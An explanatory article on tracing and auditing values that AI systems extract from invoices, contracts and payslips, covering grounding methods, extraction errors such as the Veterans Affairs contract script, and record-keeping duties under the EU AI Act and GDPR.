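# Auditability and traceability of AI document processing in law, finance and administration

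## What does it mean to trace and audit a value taken from a document?

Document extraction means taking specified information out of a document and returning it as structured data. Companies and public bodies do this with invoices, contracts, tax forms, court filings and application forms. Until recently the work was mostly manual. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) describes office staff reading filings, claims and purchase orders and typing the values into a system of record, the database that an organisation treats as authoritative. Software has been taking over the task for some years. *Deep Learning Based Key Information Extraction from Business Documents* (Rombach and Fettke, 2025) reviews 130 methods published between 2017 and 2024.

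An auditor, a tax inspector, a judge, or a supplier who received the wrong amount may later want to check a value taken from a document. Whether they can depends on traceability and auditability. Traceability means that a person can follow the value back through every step that changed it to its place in the source document. Auditability means that an independent person can use stored records to check whether the value is right and how the system produced it.

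A hypothetical three-page supplier invoice shows a net amount of 1,200.00, tax of 84.00 and a total due of 1,284.00. The total appears in the summary on page 1, in the totals row on page 3, and on the remittance slip, which the customer returns with the payment. The accounting system now contains the entry "total due = 1,284.00". What would an auditor need before accepting it?

### From the invoice to the accounts

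Extraction software works from a schema, which is a list of fields with their types and descriptions. A field is one piece of information, such as "total due". As Zhang and colleagues point out, one invoice schema has to cover invoices from every vendor, however different they look. A typical pipeline then runs like this:

1. The system takes in the file and splits it into pages. Some PDFs contain their text as characters, while a scan contains only pixels.
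2. Optical character recognition (OCR) turns each page image into words, each with its position. Some systems skip this step and pass the page images straight to a model.
3. A model extracts the fields in the schema and returns them, usually as JSON, a plain-text format for names and values. A field that the document leaves unanswered should come back as null.
4. Normalisation code puts the values into a standard form. The characters "1,284.00" become the number 1284.00, and "3 March 2026" becomes 2026-03-03.
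5. Validation rules test the result. Here they might check that 1,200.00 plus 84.00 makes 1,284.00 and that the supplier is on the vendor list.
6. A person reviews the fields that failed a rule or that the system marked as uncertain, and may type over them.
7. The system exports the values to the accounts, and the total becomes a payment.

A value can change after the model returns it, during normalisation or review. If a clerk typed over an invoice total, a link to the source page may no longer show where the number came from. *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook* (2026) describes laboratory software that labels every value by its source: "Reader" for a value that a program extracted from a file, "Derived", "Manual", or "Unknown". When a user edits a "Reader" value, the software relabels it "Manual" and keeps a note of the earliest reader. An invoice system needs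 similar labels, because otherwise a human correction and a machine reading look the same in the accounts.

### Labelling words and generating text

In the older design, OCR runs first and every later step works on the words it found. *OCR-free Document Understanding Transformer* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2021) describes the conventional sequence, in which one module detects where there is text, another recognises the characters in each detected region, and a third arranges the recognised words into the desired structure. *LayoutLM* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2019) presents an influential model for the third step. The model takes each word with its coordinates on the page and predicts a tag that marks the word as the beginning, middle or end of a field, as a complete field, or as irrelevant.

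On the example invoice, OCR would return three instances of "1,284.00", each with its own position, and the model would tag one or more of them as the total. Because the model selects the value from words on the page, the value already has a position. Even if the OCR misreads the figure as 1,234.00, the stored position still leads to the printed 1,284.00, and anyone who compares the two can see the mistake.

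However, a system that can only copy OCR text inherits its defects. For *DocVQA*, Mathew, Karatzas and Jawahar (2020) collected 50,000 questions about document images and told annotators to enter the answers verbatim from the page. Even so, the correct answer was a continuous stretch of the OCR output for only 87 percent of the test questions. A system limited to copying such a stretch could not have answered the rest exactly right.

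Kim and colleagues removed OCR altogether, partly because its errors spread in this way, and partly because it takes a lot of computing and adapts poorly to different languages and document types. In their model, Donut, an encoder converts the page image into a set of vectors, and a decoder generates text from those vectors one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The finished sequence converts directly into JSON. No step in this process selects a word on the page. Current multimodal models, which take page images as well as text and generate text, can do the same job for almost any schema.

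Values became easier to extract for several practical reasons. Rombach and Fettke note that a model with a classification layer needs retraining before it can do a different task, but a generative model can often adapt with a new prompt. Some methods also learn from document images paired only with the target values, so annotators don't have to label every word and its position. Generative models can also produce nested output directly, such as an invoice listing items, each with a quantity and price. Labelling methods usually need extra processing to rebuild that hierarchy.

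Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) observe in *OCR in the Foundation Model Era* that plain Markdown, HTML or LaTeX output from generative systems generally does not record which region of the image each element came from. The general-purpose multimodal models and coding agents that Zhang and colleagues tested return no source evidence by default. So if such a model returns 1,234.00 for the invoice, a search of the pages finds nothing, and the checker cannot tell whether the model misread a digit, calculated the number or invented it. If it returns the correct 1,284.00, the search finds that number in three places, and the checker cannot tell which of them, if any, the model used.

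A value that a model returns may not come from the document at all. Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on synthetic bank cheques. On held-out cheques from the same generator, it scored 0.983 on F1, an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect. When they gave it 400 cheques from a public dataset with a different layout and date format, it returned the date "06/05/2024" for every one. All of its training records had contained the year 2024, and the model had evidently learned to produce a date without reading one from the cheque.

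Models can also replace what is on the page with something more plausible. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, scrambled letters inside words, rendered the altered text clearly, and asked 15 systems to transcribe it. The two traditional OCR systems never restored the original word. Such restorations made up 27 percent of the errors on scrambled words by the multimodal model Qwen3.5-4B, and 59 percent of those by olmOCR-2-7B, a model specialised for OCR. Similarly, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, altered text from Ancient Greek and Arabic editions and found that transcriptions by all five multimodal models they tested differed more from the altered text than those by traditional systems. A silent correction can be worse for an auditor than an obvious misreading, because it may hide the discrepancy the auditor is looking for.

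These findings have limits. Gemini-3-Flash restored none of the scrambled words in the English test, and the test altered words in running text, so it gives no rate for amounts on invoices. Rombach and Fettke report that models rarely generate text that is absent from the document, with rates below 1 percent in some cases. But a low rate does not show whether a particular value is one of those errors.

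The contrast between the designs is not absolute either. Some generative models return coordinates along with the text, but those coordinates are themselves a prediction. Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues (2026) stress in *VERDICT* that a value can be correct while its location is wrong, and the reverse. OCR-based systems help an auditor only if someone keeps the positions. Skalický, Šimsa and colleagues (2022) complained in *Business Document Information Extraction* that the common definitions of the task did not require a location, although people validating the results need one.

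### Accuracy, explanation and three kinds of audit

Accuracy is the share of values in a batch that are right, and it does not show which ones are wrong. A system can be 99 percent accurate without recording where any value came from. If a less accurate system records the exact source of every value, a checker can find each mistake within seconds.

Traceability can also be temporary. Suppose the review screen highlights the total on page 3 while the clerk is looking at it, but the system then exports only the number to the accounts and deletes the rest. The clerk can trace the value that afternoon, but it is not auditable, because an auditor who arrives a year later cannot trace it.

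A language model's explanation for an output is often a reasoning trace, the text it generates on its way to an answer. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) contrasts such a trace with the provenance chain of a system that decides legal eligibility. That system lists the criteria that contributed to each decision and cites a legislative clause for each criterion, with a document identifier, a section path and a direct quote. A separate program resolves the citations against the source material. A reader can then compare the quote with the statute without having to trust the model's account of itself.

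Quotes can serve a similar purpose in extraction. The pipeline in *From Chaos to Clarity* (2026), built for biomedical papers, has the model fill a parallel field with the exact sentences that justify each classification, so that reviewers can verify the interpretation. But the model generates the quote too, so it only becomes evidence once a person or program has found it in the document.

An audit can cover a single value, a process or a whole organisation. An audit of a value checks, for example, whether the total on an invoice really is 1,284.00. An audit of a process checks whether the pipeline handles invoices as its operators intend, for example by sampling values, confirming that the review step took place, or rerunning old extractions to see whether the results have changed. An audit of an organisation examines its policies, responsibilities and controls. A company with an excellent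 AI policy may still pay the wrong amount on an invoice, and one correct invoice is little evidence that the other 40,000 are correct.

### Bounding boxes and levels of grounding

Grounding links a value to the page, passage or words that support it. The most exact form in common use is the bounding box, a rectangle on the page defined by coordinates. Xu and colleagues place the origin at the top left of the page and write a box as (x₀, y₀, x₁, y₁), giving its upper left and lower right corners. Because page sizes vary, they scale every coordinate to a range of 0 to 1,000.

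A box of (700, 820, 790, 840) on an A4 page therefore marks a rectangle about 19 millimetres wide and 6 high, towards the lower right, which is a plausible place for a total. Rombach and Fettke instead define a box by its top left corner, width and height, so the same four numbers would describe a rectangle that runs off the page. A later checker cannot use the coordinates if they don't know the convention or if their copy of the page has been rotated or rescaled.

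Systems ground values at several levels, and each one leaves the checker a different amount of work:

| Level | Pointer for "total due" | Work left for the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Document | The invoice file | Read all three pages |
| Page | Page 3 | Find the right figure among the amounts on the page |
| Element (paragraph or table) | The totals table on page 3 | Pick the right row and column |
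| Word | A box around "1,284.00" in the totals row | Compare the characters and read the label beside them |

On a dense financial page, page-level grounding may be less useful than a box around the value. Zhang and colleagues note that a reviewer with only a page reference still has to find the value among similar candidates. They also found that systems identify the right page much more reliably than the right words.

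A value's location can also be given without coordinates. *Quantitative Evidence Mining for Plausibility-Aware Biomedical AI* (2026) recommends a character span within a paragraph for prose, and a row, column and header path for tables. For the total, "totals row, amount column" has an advantage over a bounding box alone because it includes the reason for thinking the number is the total.

A value can also have several locations, or none. The invoice total appears in three places. Skalický and colleagues allow a single printed date to belong to several line items, so several values can share one location. A blank field has no words to point to, and a calculated value may depend on several boxes without appearing in any of them.

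### What the auditor needs for "total due = 1,284.00"

An auditor first has to know that the file on the screen is the invoice the supplier sent, in the version the system processed. A box around the figure in the totals row then lets the auditor check whether the extracted characters match those in the document. The auditor can also read the label beside the figure to confirm that it is the total due, rather than a subtotal or a balance carried over from last month.

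All three occurrences of the value agree here, so it hardly matters which one the system points to. But if the remittance slip showed 1,184.00 because the supplier had deducted a credit of 100.00, the auditor would need to know which figure the schema meant by "total due", and even a perfectly placed box on page 3 would not show that.

The sum 1,200.00 + 84.00 = 1,284.00 is easy to check and further supports the extracted values. But it would also be correct if the system had taken all three amounts from a different invoice in the same email.

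The last thing to check is the value's history, which includes which software produced it, whether normalisation changed it, and whether a person typed over it. None of this is visible on the page, so the system has to write an evidence record while it processes the invoice. This record is everything stored about the value so that someone can check it later. The laboratory software described earlier reports any value without a source record as "Unknown", because nobody can reconstruct its provenance afterwards.

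## Why is high accuracy not enough in legal, financial and administrative work?

An evidence record takes work to build and maintain, so an organisation whose extraction is 99 percent accurate may see little reason to keep one. A well-documented case of extraction without such records occurred at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals for military veterans.

### The Veterans Affairs contract script

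In February 2025 an executive order gave US agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body then run by Elon Musk, joined the review at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). ProPublica (2025) reports that he started on 17 March and wrote the first version of a contract-reading script the next day. The script sent each contract to an older OpenAI model in two passes. The model first extracted details such as the contract number and the "total contract value", then classified the contract as "munchable" or not, Lavingia's word for one that the VA could cancel.

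In both passes the model received only the first 10,000 characters of the document, about 2,500 words. Experts told ProPublica that OpenAI models could take inputs more than 50 times as long. Lavingia replied that he had to use an older model that the VA already had a contract for.

The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or $37.4 billion in total, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Simple arithmetic would have revealed the problem. In a press release that March, *VA to terminate 585 non-mission-critical or duplicative contracts* (2025), the department valued all of its nearly 90,000 contracts at just over $67 billion, so about 1 percent of the contracts would have accounted for more than half of the money.

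The script flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of them by June 2025. One of the cancelled contracts paid for maintaining a gene sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments. This overlap doesn't prove that the script caused any cancellation, since the VA had already announced 585 cancellations on 5 March, almost two weeks before the script existed.

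Lavingia acknowledged mistakes and told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." He said that VA staff later corrected the wrong values and that nobody terminated a contract without human review. The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, called the review a "commonsense precedent" and said that contracting experts and senior staff had examined each decision several times.

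Outsiders had little means of checking whether all of this was true. Even VA employees told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decision on a given contract. A record of each extracted value, any correction to it and who made that correction would have shown whether staff fixed the $34 million figures in time.

Two senators asked the VA's inspector general to investigate. In September 2026, the inspector general found that the VA had terminated 435 contracts worth about $1.1 billion, out of 2,210 contract actions reviewed, as Mordowanec (2026) reports in *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year*. According to Oliverio (2026), in *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds*, the department had initially reported $120.9 billion, which is more than its own figure for all its contracts.

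The largest single error gave Bureaucracy Times' *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026) its title. The inspector general attributed the inflated values to a faulty dashboard and to officials who did not know contracting terms. The article does not mention Lavingia's script, so these errors may have nothing to do with AI. People and ordinary software can also produce contract values that nobody checks against the contract.

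### What a source location would have exposed

Suppose the script had stored a page and a bounding box for every contract value. A reviewer who looked at the marked place would have caught some of the errors that ProPublica describes and missed others:

| Error | What the reviewer would have found | Exposed? |
|---|---|---|
| The model invented a value | No such number in the contract | Yes |
| The model took an irrelevant number from the page | A number with the wrong label beside it | Yes |
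| The contract gave several amounts and the model took the wrong one | A genuine contract amount | Only if the reviewer knew which amount the field meant |
| The model received an outdated version of the contract | The right field in the wrong version | No |
| The relevant text came after the first 10,000 characters | A plausible passage from the opening pages | No |
| The model applied unclear criteria for cancellation | Correct values | No |

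ProPublica does not explain why $34 million came back so often. If the system had recorded where in each contract it found the figure, a reviewer could have opened a few of the 1,100 contracts and checked whether it was there. If it was not, the model had made it up, much as the cheque-reading model described earlier produced the same date for 400 cheques.

Errors from outdated versions are harder to catch, because the box would correctly mark the total in the old version. A reviewer would need to know which version the script had read and have another source to compare it with. Experts told ProPublica that USASpending, a public database of federal spending, already held accurate contract values. Looking up the contract value there would have been better than extracting it, with or without a box.

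In one case the model returned "not found" for every field and still classed the contract as munchable, treating it as administrative support. The contract was actually for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff at VA medical centres use to reposition patients. Because no fields were found, the script would have had no location to store. But a reviewer who saw the empty fields beside a recommendation to cancel would have had good reason to open the file.

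The model correctly described the purpose of the internet service contracts, but then reasoned that internet service was far removed from patient care and that the VA could probably provide it in-house. The fault was in the instructions, so source locations would not have helped.

### When the stored page is wrong

A source location is reliable only if the page it points to is accurate. In July 2013 David Kriesel, a German technology researcher, scanned a construction plan on a Xerox office machine and noticed that some room sizes had changed. ITPro's *Xerox rushes to patch number swapping scanning flaw* reports that 21.11 became 14.13 in one case. The changes occurred with OCR (text recognition) switched off.

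The cause was image compression, as Kriesel explains in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*. The machine cut the page into small segments, grouped the ones that looked alike, and stored one segment per group. When it wrongly grouped a 6 with an 8, the saved page showed a crisp 8 where the 6 had been, which changed 65 to 85 in one cost table.

Xerox described such substitutions as unlikely in normal documents at factory settings. Kriesel then reproduced them with the recommended compression and an even higher resolution, and Xerox confirmed an eight-year-old software bug. Kriesel estimates it affected hundreds of thousands of machines. In 2015 Germany's federal IT security office banned the image format involved, JBIG2, from archival use, although Kriesel blames the way Xerox compressed images rather than the format.

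A model that read 85 from that cost table would have read the scan correctly, so an accuracy test based on the scan would count the value as right. A box marking the value on the scan would show the checker a clear 85. Kriesel noticed the errors only because the numbers were inconsistent. One room was labelled with a smaller area than a neighbour that was visibly smaller, and the 85 broke the ascending order of its column. A checker needs the original paper, or a copy made some other way, to recover the true number.

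### One error in a hundred

Lavingia's script was written in a hurry and used an old model, and a careful system would make far fewer errors. Suppose such a system gets 99 percent of fields right and each document has 40 fields. If errors are independent, the chance that a whole document is right is 0.99^40, or about 67 percent. In a batch of 10,000 documents, about 4,000 of the 400,000 values will be wrong.

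| Accuracy per field | Documents with no error, if errors are independent | Wrong values in 10,000 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 13% | 20,000 |
| 99% | 67% | 4,000 |
| 99.9% | 96% | 400 |
| 99.99% | 99.6% | 40 |

Real errors are often not independent, since one bad scan or unfamiliar layout can spoil many fields at once. This changes how the 4,000 wrong values are distributed across documents, but not their total. If they filled 100 documents completely, 99 percent of the documents would be flawless, compared with only 60 percent if each wrong value were in a different document. An operator can't tell from the accuracy figure alone how the errors are distributed.

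The accuracy figure also doesn't show which values are wrong, so someone who wants to find all 4,000 errors has to check all 400,000 values. If it takes 30 seconds to find a value in a document and compare it, that is about 3,300 hours of work. If a box on the page marks the value's location and the comparison takes 5 seconds, it is about 560 hours. These times are assumptions, but they show why locations matter even to an organisation that never expects an audit.

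Accuracy scores usually count every wrong value equally. A total that is off by one cent counts as one error, and so does a $35,000 contract recorded as $34 million.

### What enterprise users need and benchmarks omit

In *Towards a new research agenda for multimodal enterprise document understanding*, Nourbakhsh, Shah and Rosé (2024) make a similar argument about office work. Two of them were at the bank J.P. Morgan, and their example is a familiar banking task. A fictional employee, Alice, has 1,000 forms that list who may sign agreements for each client. She has to enter the names, titles and signature samples into a new database, and wants software to do 70 percent of the work.

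Alice needs more than correct text. The software has to keep each person's name, title and signature together and fit them to the database. It also has to record where each item came from so that auditors can verify that she followed the proper procedure. She needs a confidence score to decide what to review.

If Alice uses a model with an F1 score of 0.99, which Nourbakhsh and colleagues treat as one mistake per 100 extractions, she still has to review everything because she doesn't know where the mistakes are. The researchers estimate that the model would save her half of her time, which is short of her target. They consider even that generous, because the model doesn't show where each value came from, so she has to find it in the form before she can check it. The 50 percent figure is an assumption, not a measurement, but the reasoning holds for any model that makes some errors, if missing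 one is unacceptable and nothing indicates where they might be.

A high benchmark score can hide how far a model is from meeting a user's needs. Nourbakhsh and colleagues examined LayoutLMv3, a successor to the word-labelling model LayoutLM, on a public set of scanned forms. Its published F1 score was 92 out of 100. The benchmark supplied layout information that a real user would not have, and without it the score fell to 83. The model processed only 4 percent of the forms without error.

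The usual scoring of answers to questions about documents also gives partial credit to wrong answers that resemble the right one, and it doesn't check where on the page a model found its answer. In one example, the right answer to a question about a signatory's title is "Senior Vice President". A hypothetical model that answers "Executive Vice President", which is someone else's title, still scores 0.625 out of 1 because the two strings are similar. Another model that gives the right answer scores 1, even if it read the words beside the wrong name. Searching the page for the answer afterwards may not show where the model read it, because the correct answer appears at least twice on the page in 8.5 percent of the training samples in the DocVQA question set.

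Nourbakhsh and colleagues also compared seven leading models as of January 2024. None both generated text and grounded its output in the page; five did only the first and two did only the second. The comparison left out general-purpose models such as GPT-4V, so it is a poor guide to current systems. Their list of what Alice needs is less outdated because it depends on her job rather than on the model.

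### Savings that auditors could not recompute

An auditor may also be unable to verify a figure because it has no usable record behind it. In a case that did not concern AI extraction, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, examined the savings that DOGE had published on its website. For grants, DOGE did not provide enough information for GAO to verify the method behind 96 percent of the reported savings.

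GAO found problems where it could examine the underlying contracts and leases. Of 264 leases that DOGE listed as terminated, 108 were already headed for termination before DOGE existed. DOGE also claimed $1.7 billion in savings from ending a military health IT contract that GAO found had not been terminated, Defense News (2026) reports. For most of the grant savings, GAO could not determine whether DOGE had calculated them correctly. Similarly, an auditor cannot verify an extracted total that has no source, even though the total may well be correct.

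### When accuracy is enough

Organisations relied for decades on data that clerks typed in, and few organisations could trace a typed number to its place on a page. Some have a second person check each entry, which banks call maker-checker. This reduces errors but may not leave any link to the source. If that was good enough for clerks, it seems odd to demand more of software that makes fewer mistakes. Checking a random sample can also show how accurate a system is for much less money than checking every value.

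Cost is also a fair concern, although storage is a small part of it. At a kilobyte per value, records for all 400,000 values in the example would take up 400 megabytes. Building and testing the links costs far more. Requiring a model to give source locations may also reduce its performance. Nourbakhsh and colleagues concede that where missing an item has serious consequences, users might prefer a model that finds more items over one that shows its sources.

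The comparison with clerks has a weakness, because one software fault can repeat the same mistake across thousands of documents. Sampling is a good way to detect such repeated mistakes. Even if Lavingia had run the script on all 90,000 contracts, a random check of 300 would very probably have found at least one of the 1,100 false values. But a sample provides little information about any particular contract outside it, and a supplier about to lose a contract is concerned with that particular contract.

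Human review is also a weaker substitute for records when reviewers have little time. In February 2025, before the script existed, VA officials received 1,049 contract actions to review and report on in less than 11 hours, according to Bureaucracy Times. One person would have had under 38 seconds for each, though several offices shared the work. Heckman (2026) reports in *VA's contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews* that the inspector general nevertheless found staff generally complied with the rules for terminating contracts. Complying with those rules does not mean the values on the lists were right.

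Accuracy and regular sampling are enough when no decision depends on a single value. Examples are sorting incoming mail, building a search index, or estimating how much an agency spends on each type of service. Random errors tend to matter little in such estimates, but the operator still has to look for errors that all skew in the same direction, like the $34 million figures.

A lawyer searching 5,000 contracts for a clause may reasonably choose the model that finds the most instances, even if it identifies only the contract and not where the clause appears. The lawyer will read each clause it finds anyway, and source locations don't reveal clauses the model missed. For small invoices, an automatic match against the purchase order may catch most wrong totals, so a simple record may be enough.

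Tracing every value matters most when a single value can trigger a large payment, end a contract, reduce a benefit or change published accounts. The person affected may dispute that value months later, and the organisation then has to show where it came from, however accurate the system was on other people's documents. In some of these cases, the law requires records anyway.

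## What records do AI, data protection and administrative laws require?

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets detailed record-keeping rules for AI systems, but as of December 2026 its logging duties don't yet bind anyone who extracts data from documents. They were due to start on 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed them to 2 December 2027 at the earliest because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For now, people who want to check what a system read from their documents have to rely on data protection law and on the older duties of public bodies to give reasons and keep records.

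### When extraction is high-risk

The AI Act's record-keeping duties apply to "high-risk" systems. An extraction system is normally high-risk only if its intended purpose appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. Listed uses that can involve reading documents include assessing a person's creditworthiness, deciding who gets public benefits, pricing life and health insurance, filtering job applications, examining asylum claims, and helping judges to research facts.

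The list does not include paying suppliers, reviewing commercial contracts or preparing company accounts, however much money is at stake. A script like the one that read supplier contracts at Veterans Affairs would probably not be high-risk in the EU.

A system with a listed use can still escape the high-risk category under Article 6(3). The text in *Article 6 classification rules for high risk AI systems* exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The system has to meet one of four conditions:

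- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of an activity that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human assessment.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

The Act's recitals are introductory paragraphs that explain the law but are not binding on their own. Recital 53 gives "an AI system that transforms unstructured data into structured data" as an example of a narrow procedural task. That is nearly the definition of extraction, so a vendor might conclude that no extraction tool is high-risk.

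The European Commission reads the exception more narrowly in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026). According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the draft denies the exception to any part of a larger AI system if the system's combined output materially influences a decision about an individual. Another firm, Freshfields, reports that a component can stay outside the high-risk category only if it is genuinely separable, does strictly procedural or preparatory work, and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose.

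Human involvement does not change the classification either. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes the draft on this point but adds that the type of involvement may help a provider show that the system's task is narrow or preparatory.

The disagreement is about what "materially influencing" a decision means. A misread salary can turn an acceptance into a rejection, which supports the Commission's reading. But almost any structured data can contain an error that changes a decision, so if the possibility of such an error were enough, the example in recital 53 would cover almost nothing. The recital makes more sense for tools that sort or index documents, where a person still reads the original before deciding. The guidelines are a draft, and even a final version would not bind the courts.

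Under the Act, the exception also does not cover systems that profile people, which means automatically evaluating personal aspects such as their economic situation. A system that turns the salary on a payslip into an affordability rating is profiling, though one that only copies the salary probably is not.

A provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A provider that relies on the exception must document its reasons before the system goes on the market or into use, and must register the system in an EU database. The European Union's amendments kept these duties and confirmed that authorities can request the written assessment. But they removed the short summary of the reasons from the registration form, so the public will be able to see which condition a provider relied on but not why the provider thought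 it applied.

Under Article 25, a bank can also become a provider without selling anything, for example if it changes the purpose of a general document reader to assessing creditworthiness. The original supplier must then normally help with documentation and testing, unless it clearly prohibited turning its system into a high-risk one. A bank that overlooks such a prohibition could have to give regulators documentation that it cannot get from the supplier.

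### Logs under Articles 12, 19 and 26

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, with a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". The logs must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system once it is on the market, and monitor its operation by the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

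Article 12 lists required log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must contain the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The Act has no such list for a system that reads payslips, though a comparable one might include the payslip, the extracted salary and the reviewer's name.

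Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same rule for deployers. Banks and other financial institutions store the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires.

Six months may be too short for a dispute. For example, a benefits office that rejects an application in January and keeps the log for only six months may delete it in July, before the applicant discovers in September that the office used the wrong income. An "appropriate" period should arguably last at least as long as the applicant can appeal, but Article 26 does not state this. Data protection law also prevents organisations from keeping personal data indefinitely just in case. datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* describes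 the six-month minimum as a "legal baseline" for retention schedules.

A log can also leave out what people did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that current logs typically cover inputs, outputs, timestamps, model versions and errors, but not how people delegate work to a system and oversee it. If a clerk corrects an extracted salary and the log contains only the model's output, the log and the final decision will show different numbers with no explanation. According to the paper, such logs are insufficient under Article 12 for high-risk work. No regulator has had to rule on this because the article does not apply yet.

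Article 26 also requires deployers to assign competent people to oversee the system, to monitor how it operates, and to tell people when it is used to make or assist decisions about them. None of these duties guarantees that anyone checks a particular extracted value against the document.

### Explanations under Article 86

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The deployer must explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

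The Article 86 right to an explanation applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. An article published by AlgoSoc therefore argues that it may have limited practical effect beside the similar right in data protection law. It could still matter when a person makes the final decision, because Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), wants these explanations to enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. If the system misread an applicant's salary, being told "we used AI to assess your income" would be of little use without the income figure.

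### An invoice tool and a payslip reader

A wholesaler uses an extraction tool to read the supplier, number and date on each invoice and file the PDF in the right folder. This is not an Annex III use, so the wholesaler does not need the exception for narrow procedural tasks. Nobody has to write an assessment, register the tool or keep logs under Article 26. The same would be true if the tool also extracted the total due and the wholesaler paid it, although tax and accounting rules would still require records.

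A lender or benefits office uses another tool to read applicants' payslips. One payslip shows monthly pay of 2,140.00, but the tool returns 1,240.00. The figure goes into an AI system that assesses the application, and the applicant is turned down. On the Commission's draft reading, the payslip reader is part of a high-risk system. A provider might instead argue that its tool only turns a payslip into structured data and is separate from the assessment. The applicant's rights depend heavily on which of them is right:

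| Duty | Invoice-filing tool | Payslip reader, if high-risk | Payslip reader, if the exception applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasons for relying on the exception | No | No | Yes |
| Registration by the provider | No | Yes | Yes, in a shorter form |
| Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | No | Yes | No |
| Human oversight and notice to the applicant | No | Yes | No |
| Explanation under Article 86 | No | Yes, if its conditions are met | No |
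| Data protection law | If invoices contain personal data | Yes | Yes |

Even if the exception covers the payslip reader, the system that assesses the application remains high-risk and needs its own logs. Those logs might show that the system received an income of 1,240.00, but without a link to the payslip, an investigator could not tell from them whether the applicant earned that amount or the reader had swapped two digits.

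### Dates after the 2026 amendments

The amended Act applies in stages:

- **2 August 2026:** the general start date, which covers Article 86.
- **2 December 2027:** Articles 6, 12, 19 and 26 for Annex III uses, including credit and benefits.
- **2 August 2028:** the same articles for AI in products such as medical devices.
- **2 August 2030:** the deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities that were already on the market when the high-risk rules began.

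artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives August 2026 as the start of the right to an explanation, and the amendments did not postpone it. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the classification rules in Article 6 start 16 months later. The better reading is probably that applicants cannot make much use of Article 86 before December 2027, although the text does not settle this.

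The rules for existing systems also treat the lender and the benefits office differently. If a payslip reader for private lenders is on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. According to the recitals to the EU amendments, a provider can keep selling further units of the same type and model without meeting the new duties. A private lender could therefore use an old system for years without keeping Article 26 logs. The benefits office has to comply by August 2030 whether or not its system changes.

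Extraction systems change often, and replacing the underlying model could well count as a significant design change, though the amendments do not specify whether it does. A lender that wants to rely on the transitional rule would need a record of which model it used and when that model changed.

### What data protection law adds

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied in the EU since 2018, and the AI Act does not change its rules on accuracy, access and automated decisions. The GDPR covers the payslip reader whether or not the system is high-risk under the AI Act. It also covers the invoice tool when an invoice contains personal data, such as the name of a self-employed supplier.

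Article 5 of the GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. A lender that records an income of 1,240.00 for someone who earns 2,140.00 holds inaccurate data, even if its system is 99 percent accurate overall. Under the accountability principle in the same article, organisations must also be able to demonstrate that they comply.

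Accountability doesn't automatically require a record for each value. The lender could point to tests, regular samples and a procedure for corrections. But if it has kept neither the payslip nor a link to it, it will struggle to show that a disputed figure was right. The GDPR also limits how much personal data an organisation may store and for how long, so the lender can't simply keep every payslip forever.

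Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes a 2023 judgment about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that producing an automated credit score is itself a decision under Article 22 if another company "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to enter into a contract. The case concerned a score, so it does not establish that extracting a salary is itself a decision. But if a fully automated procedure uses the salary to reject someone, the extracted figure is part of that procedure.

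Under Article 15, a person subject to such a decision can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court of Justice interpreted this right in case C-203/22, *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision.

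The customer can demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the data, according to the judgment quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. A general description of how the company assesses people would therefore not be enough. A complex formula or an account of every computing step would also be inadequate if the customer couldn't follow it. The court suggested that a company might explain how far different personal data would have changed the result.

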